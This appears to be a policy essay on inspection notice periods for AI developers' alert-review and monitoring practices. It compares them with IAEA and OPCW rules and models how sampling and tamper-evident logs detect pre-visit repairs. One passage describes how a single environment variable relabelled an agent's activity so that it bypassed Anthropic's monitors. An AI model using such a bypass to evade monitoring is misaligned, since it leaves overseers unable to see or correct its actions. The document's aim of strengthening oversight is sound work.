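How much notice an inspector can safely give depends on the kind of evidence the inspection relies on. With a month's notice, a developer can alter files on its own servers and easily put extra staff on duty for the day, but it can't alter a log that somebody else already holds.

### What notice puts at risk

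Suppose again that on 1 October, inspectors tell the invented developer they will arrive on 2 November to check how staff reviewed serious alerts from July to September.

| Evidence | Examples | What staff could change in October |
|---|---|---|
| Records fixed before notice and held where the developer can't edit them | An outside firm's copy of the event log, a cloud company's bills for computing | Nothing, though the records may have been incomplete from the start |
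| Records the developer can edit | Closed alerts, written reasons, rotas, instructions | Fill in missing reasons, regrade alerts, rewrite instructions |
| Conditions that exist only during the visit | Reviewers on shift, monitoring settings, training runs in progress, what staff say | Add reviewers, tighten settings, postpone a run, brief interviewees |

None of these changes has to be dishonest, but an inspector who arrived after them would see a better-staffed weekend than any in the summer.

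Most of the records an inspector wants are probably on the developer's computers, where someone in the company can edit them. Having a separate infrastructure team keep the log helps, but that team reports to the same executives as the monitoring team.

A developer can make its log tamper-evident without handing it over. Each night, its software computes a short code, called a hash, from the day's log and the previous day's hash, and sends it to an outsider. If anyone later changes an entry from July, the recomputed hashes for that day and every later day won't match the ones the outsider holds. The outsider learns nothing about the contents of the log. Brundage and colleagues want tamper-evident logging across a developer's whole infrastructure for the most demanding audits. However, a log that was false or incomplete when the software wrote it would still match its hash.

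Monitoring settings are especially easy to change. When METR's evaluator attacked Anthropic's monitoring, the monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it runs, relabelled an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitors. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic used this to mislead anyone, but staff could correct such a setting in seconds before a visit and change it back just as quickly afterwards.

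Inspectors can often check records that cover a longer period instead of relying on what they see during the visit. For example, the change history of the monitoring settings shows how they were set throughout the summer, rather than only on 2 November. Login records show staffing over time, and records of computing use can show whether the developer moved a large training run out of the week of the visit. There is no similar record to check interview answers against, so it is harder to detect whether the developer briefed the staff being interviewed.

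### How repairs change the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that 120 of the 1,200 alert files (10%) have a fault that isn't obvious at a glance, such as a written reason that doesn't fit what the agent did. An inspector who draws 29 files at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty file.

Suppose that staff use October to repair or hide four fifths of the faults. Only 24 remain, in 2% of the files. The chance that the same sample of 29 files contains a fault is now 1 − 0.98^29, or about 44%. To get back to 95%, the inspector would have to read 149 files. If staff repaired or hid only half the faults, the chance would be about 77%, and if they repaired or hid nine tenths, about 25%.

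A repair misleads the inspector only if it conceals what was there before. If a reviewer adds a better reason in October, dates it October and leaves the old one in place, the inspector can still count the file as faulty in August. If staff overwrite the old reason, but a log they can't edit records every change, the inspector can look for late edits as well as faults. With 96 edited files and 24 faulty ones, there are still 120 files in which the inspector could find a problem, and the chance of drawing at least one of them is again about 95%. The chance is the same if the inspector draws the sample from a copy made before 1 October.

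The length of notice matters because repairs take time. If checking a file takes an hour, the developer's twelve reviewers would need two and a half weeks of full-time work to check all 1,200. In two working days, they could check only 192. If faults are spread evenly, they would find about 19, and fixing those would lower the inspector's chance of finding a fault only from 95% to 92%. Short notice protects less well against faults that a computer can find. A computer can find files with no written reason in seconds, and a careless manager could have the blanks filled in within hours.

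If the developer knew which 29 files the inspector would read, the reviewers could check them all in an afternoon.

### Why inspectors give notice

Some of the reasons for notice are practical. Charnock and colleagues list the vetting, company-managed devices, supervised workspaces and escorts that a developer may need to arrange before outsiders can see sensitive systems. Similarly, when the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide secured offices and workstations in a lockable room, and the inspectors get read-only access to relevant systems.

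Advance notice also makes it more likely that the staff the inspectors need will be there. If the only engineer who understands the alert filter is on holiday, the inspectors may have to come back, and qualified evaluators are scarce. Charnock and colleagues point out that a surprise visit might also force the developer to pause or modify a large training run, which could be expensive.

While inspections remain voluntary, cooperation may be the strongest reason to announce them. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be less willing to accept unannounced visits, and if a developer refuses to admit an inspector, the inspector learns nothing about its alerts. Staff may also be more open with an inspector they were expecting.

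Governments help sites prepare for some inspections. The UK government (2016) publishes a guide for chemical plants that covers the inspection process from notification onwards and includes advice on preparing. In its rules, the US Bureau of Industry and Security tells sites expecting a nuclear inspection to identify any national security information or export-controlled military technology on the premises. This is a legitimate use of notice, because the site needs to know what to protect before inspectors arrive.

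These arguments are better reasons to prepare early than to announce each visit early. Once a developer has vetted a team, set aside a room and issued laptops, it no longer needs a month's notice, though it might need a day to find a supervisor.

### Why notice weakens the evidence

A developer can use the notice period to select and improve what inspectors see. Charnock and colleagues specifically mention curated documents and pressure on staff. The mining and auditing cases show that staff can make such preparations on a large scale even when the rules forbid them.

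Staff may also slacken between visits, as the nursing-home studies found even though those visits were officially unannounced. Keeping each date secret therefore isn't enough if staff can easily guess the timing.

### Four ways to time a visit

Charnock and colleagues compare four approaches to timing.

An ad hoc visit happens when the developer and the evaluator both want one. METR's work at Anthropic in March was an example, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. These visits are easy to set up and useful for trying out methods. But a developer may be more willing to invite evaluators when it expects a good report, so the published results could make the industry look more careful than it is.

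Periodic visits take place on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. They let evaluators check whether the developer fixed earlier faults and compare results over time. But the developer always knows when the next visit is due.

Event-based visits follow a trigger that both sides agree on in advance, such as a jump in a model's capabilities, a change in what agents may do or the failure of a safeguard. A developer can't plan for an accident the way it can for a scheduled visit, but it is usually the only one who knows that the trigger has occurred. If the trigger at the invented developer were five late reviews in one weekend, the evaluators would depend on the monitoring team to report its own lapse.

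Charnock and colleagues describe random spot checks, in which the developer agrees to a period when an unannounced visit may happen but doesn't know the day. Evaluators are then more likely to see normal work, and the developer has a reason to keep standards up throughout the period. Charnock and colleagues add that surprise may help little where the developer would struggle to manipulate the evidence anyway.

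That seems right, and it helps inspectors decide which checks to make unannounced. They could gain a lot by arriving without warning on a Sunday to see who is watching the queue, but almost nothing by doing so to read an outside copy of the July log. A developer might agree to a few surprise staffing checks more readily than to a full unannounced inspection.

Charnock and colleagues consider all four second best to having evaluators stay continuously. Until that is feasible, they would use periodic visits, with extra visits after major events.

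### How much notice nuclear and chemical sites get

Inspectors who check for secret weapons programmes also have to examine sites full of confidential technology, and their rules let them give much less than a month's notice. The IAEA checks that states aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

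| Type of visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| IAEA, most visits under its Additional Protocol | 24 hours |
| IAEA, another place on a site that inspectors are already visiting | 2 hours |
| IAEA, a random portion of routine inspections | None |
| OPCW, routine visits to many ordinary chemical plants | 120 hours |
| OPCW, challenge inspections | 12 hours before the team enters the country |

The Additional Protocol is a voluntary agreement that widens the IAEA's access and becomes binding once in force. By March 2023, 141 states had one in force, according to the IAEA. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) gives the notice periods as 24 hours and two hours. The two-hour notice can be even shorter "in exceptional circumstances", according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations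 Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

The power to arrive without notice is much older. East Germany's agreement with the IAEA, printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), let the agency carry out part of its routine inspections unannounced, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". The agreement also required the IAEA, whenever practicable, to tell the government the general periods in which it expected to inspect, announced or not. This is close to the spot check within an agreed period that Charnock and colleagues propose.

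Even an unannounced inspector may have to wait at the gate. The Swiss government's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* requires a nuclear facility to grant access within two hours of the inspectors' arrival. In the United States, if someone claims to represent the IAEA, an NRC rule requires the plant to telephone the NRC within an hour about the person's credentials and to refuse entry until the NRC has confirmed them.

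The OPCW gives longer notice for routine inspections. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the notice is at least 120 hours for plants that make the least restricted group of listed chemicals and for certain plants that make unlisted ones. US authorities try to pass the notice on to the plant within six hours.

A challenge inspection is different because one state has formally accused another of a possible breach. The treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the OPCW to name the site at least 12 hours before its team reaches the country's point of entry. The accused state must then let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival at the point of entry. With the minimum notice, the total could be 120 hours, or five days, much of which allows for a dispute over the site's boundary.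 At most facilities the state has already declared, the boundary is largely settled. The team should reach those sites within 24 hours and get in after a briefing of at most three hours, for a total of up to 39 hours with the minimum notice.

AI inspectors could save time in the same way by settling access terms before they need them. If they are still arguing with the developer on the morning of the visit about whether the alert log is in scope, the delay gives the developer extra time to prepare.

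These notice periods suit evidence that is hard to remove. A state can't easily dismantle a reactor in a day, and inspectors can take samples that may reveal traces of what was there. But a developer can rewrite an editable alert file in seconds, so twenty-four hours may be fairly long notice for that file, even though it is short for a nuclear site.

### Protecting secrets without hiding the answer

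Both inspectorates use managed access, which lets a site protect confidential material while inspectors get the answers they need. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to arrange managed access with the state on request and to protect the state's confidential information, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a factsheet from the American nuclear security agency, NNSA.

The chemical weapons treaty has more detailed rules for challenge inspections. A state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain the listed chemicals or their breakdown products. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings to inspect instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

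In return, the state must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches, and it may not use these protections to conceal a breach. If it keeps inspectors away from an object or place, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspected breach. For example, it might lift part of the cover on a covered machine. The state can also manage access during routine visits to plants that make unlisted chemicals, according to Acts Online's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*.

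The invented developer could treat an alert file similarly. It could black out the name of an unreleased model and the purpose of the experiment, but leave the agent's actions, the times and the reviewer's decision visible. If it withheld a whole file, it would have to give the inspector some other proof, such as letting one vetted adviser read the file on the developer's own screen. "Every reasonable effort" is vague, and no treaty binds an AI developer to it, so the inspection contract would have to define what counts as enough.

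### Fixing the evidence before notice

A preservation order requires the developer to stop deleting or overwriting relevant records. It is useful only if it arrives no later than the notice of the visit. The inspector could send both on 1 October and require the infrastructure team to copy the alert files that day and record the copy's hash with an outsider.

The OPCW does something comparable with traffic. No later than 12 hours after a challenge team reaches the country, the state must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the suspected site. When the inspectors reach the site, they take over the monitoring and may inspect departing vehicles under managed access. The treaty exempts personal cars and people on foot. A site could also have a full day in which nobody records what leaves, because the state gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives and another 12 hours before it must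 start recording.

A preservation order has the same weakness, because the developer carries it out. Somebody could delete a file in the hour before the copy is made, and the inspector would never know unless an earlier record listed it. Automatic nightly copies would reduce the time available for such a deletion to a day, but they cost money to store, and some files may contain personal data that the company is legally required to delete.

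Inspectors can also set a look-back period that ends before they give notice. The period from July to September qualifies because the reviewers who closed those alerts didn't know about the visit. But if inspectors come every autumn, staff may expect them by September. Inspectors could instead choose several weeks at random from the previous twelve months and name them on arrival. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers change their monitoring constantly, so findings date quickly, and a clean record from the summer may be weak evidence about the software in use in November. A look-back period also doesn't protect against tampering if staff can edit the old files without leaving a trace.

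### Naming files and people on the day

If the inspectors keep the sample secret until the morning of the visit, the developer has to check all 1,200 files to be safe. But then the inspectors can't read the files in advance, or see that three of the alerts concern a biology model and ask a biologist to join. They could draw the sample in stages, starting with ten files on the first morning and choosing the rest once they understand what they are seeing.

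Keeping the inspector's selection secret works less well for interviews. The invented developer has only twelve reviewers, so the head of monitoring can brief all of them without knowing which ones the inspector will call. Some reviewers may also be on leave or asleep after a night shift. When someone is missing, an inspector should ask for the rota and leave records, and speak to that person by video later. A delay of a few days gives managers another chance to coach the person, but leaving out the absent weekend reviewer would be worse.

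The agreement has to give inspectors the right to choose whom they interview. If they may speak only to people on a list that the developer has approved, managers can decide before the visit most of what the inspectors will hear. The IAEA's statute, as Buchler of the IAEA quotes it, gives inspectors access at all times to "any person who by reason of his occupation deals with materials, equipment or facilities" under safeguards.

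### Arriving sooner

Vetting inspectors takes longer than almost any other preparation, so a developer can do it before anyone plans a visit. States that adopt the Additional Protocol use a streamlined process to credential IAEA inspectors within a month, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The OPCW picks each challenge inspection team from a list of specially designated inspectors, excluding citizens of the accusing and accused states.

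An AI developer could likewise clear a pool of perhaps twenty people, including specialists in several fields, and keep laptops ready for them. The pool should be much larger than an inspection team. Otherwise, the developer could guess from a request to renew one person's clearance that a visit was near. However, clearing people gives the developer a chance to reject them. States must also consent to individual IAEA inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. A contract could let the developer object to an inspector for a stated security reason and require it to report how many people it had rejected. The field is small, so it will also be hard to keep people with friends at the company out of the pool.

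Inspectors whom the developer has already cleared can make a follow-up visit at short notice. After the November inspection, two of them could return with 24 hours' notice on a random day in the next twelve months and draw 29 recent alerts. If the old habits had returned and 10% of the files were faulty again, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty file. The developer could avoid this by keeping the extra reviewers for the whole year, but it would then be following its procedures as promised.

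Follow-ups have to be scheduled at random. If they usually come within three months, the developer can relax in the fourth. The inspector also has to be prepared to go on the chosen day, even if it is a holiday. Some follow-ups could be done remotely, with a vetted inspector requesting a new sample of files over a secure connection and checking it the same day. Remote checks would be cheap enough to do often, but the inspector wouldn't see the weekend shift at work.

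Comparing a developer's records with other sources can help expose changes even when the developer has plenty of warning. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA checks states' declarations against its own inspections and other material, such as news reports and scientific papers, and recommends a similar combination for AI. A developer might alter its alert files before a November visit, but it can't easily make them agree with a cloud company's invoices or an incident report it sent to California in August. Public sources rarely include details of individual alerts, so they are better for finding a training run missing from the developer's records than a careless review of an alert.

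### Inspectors who stay

Some regulators keep inspectors permanently on site. American meat plants may slaughter animals for human food only while a federal inspector is present. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the federal supervisor of national banks keeps staff on site at those with more than $500 billion in assets. Charnock and colleagues use all three as models for continuous assessment at AI developers.

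Keeping evaluators on site continuously largely removes the notice period. The developer knows they are in the building but not what they will ask to see that morning, and it would have to keep up any extra staffing for show indefinitely. Evaluators also learn the systems and can see whether a repair lasts. At the invented developer, spending an hour on each serious alert would take about 1,200 hours a quarter. Two or three people working full time could do that, checking everything in the queue instead of a sample.

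The evaluators would still see only what reaches the queue or their desks. Staff who want to avoid them can move a discussion to a private call. If the evaluators work only office hours, the weekend reviewers remain effectively uninspected, so the contract should let evaluators visit at night and on weekends.

Familiarity with the developer's staff is the larger risk. Evaluators who eat lunch with the monitoring team for a year may find it awkward to report that the team closes alerts without reading them. Rotating evaluators helps, but each replacement has to learn the systems again. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the evaluators' coworkers who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings. Cooling-off periods would also help. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. All of these measures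 require more evaluators, who are already in short supply.

### Where an announced visit ranks

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They say their cost estimates have "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors still have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company tells them is true |
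| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | $1 million or more | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Nobody has a completely new way to evade detection |

The levels are for audits of a company's overall risk, so they don't fit a compliance inspection exactly. An announced visit of a few days would probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It would last no longer than an AAL-1 audit, but reading escalation logs and asking staff how they make decisions in practice are AAL-2 methods. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 to reveal gaps between policy and practice in the areas that auditors examine. To count as AAL-2, the visit would need to be part of a longer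 audit with much wider access.

Both levels are vulnerable if a developer has a month to correct its files before the visit. An AAL-2 auditor who assumes that 29 files are representative will be wrong if staff have quietly corrected 96 of the 120 faulty ones. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-2 can't detect sophisticated fraud, but correcting files before a visit isn't sophisticated, and the staff who do it may not think of it as deception.

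Short-notice and unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible in January 2026 but thought might be ready in late 2027 with heavy investment. Much of AAL-4 is hard because it is meant to defeat a well-funded and determined cheat, which takes specially verified hardware and several audit teams that share no dependencies. Sending two vetted people to look at an alert queue on a Sunday requires none of that. An AAL-2 auditor could add such a check now if the developer agreed. It wouldn't raise the audit to AAL-4, but it would make temporary improvements much harder to keep up.
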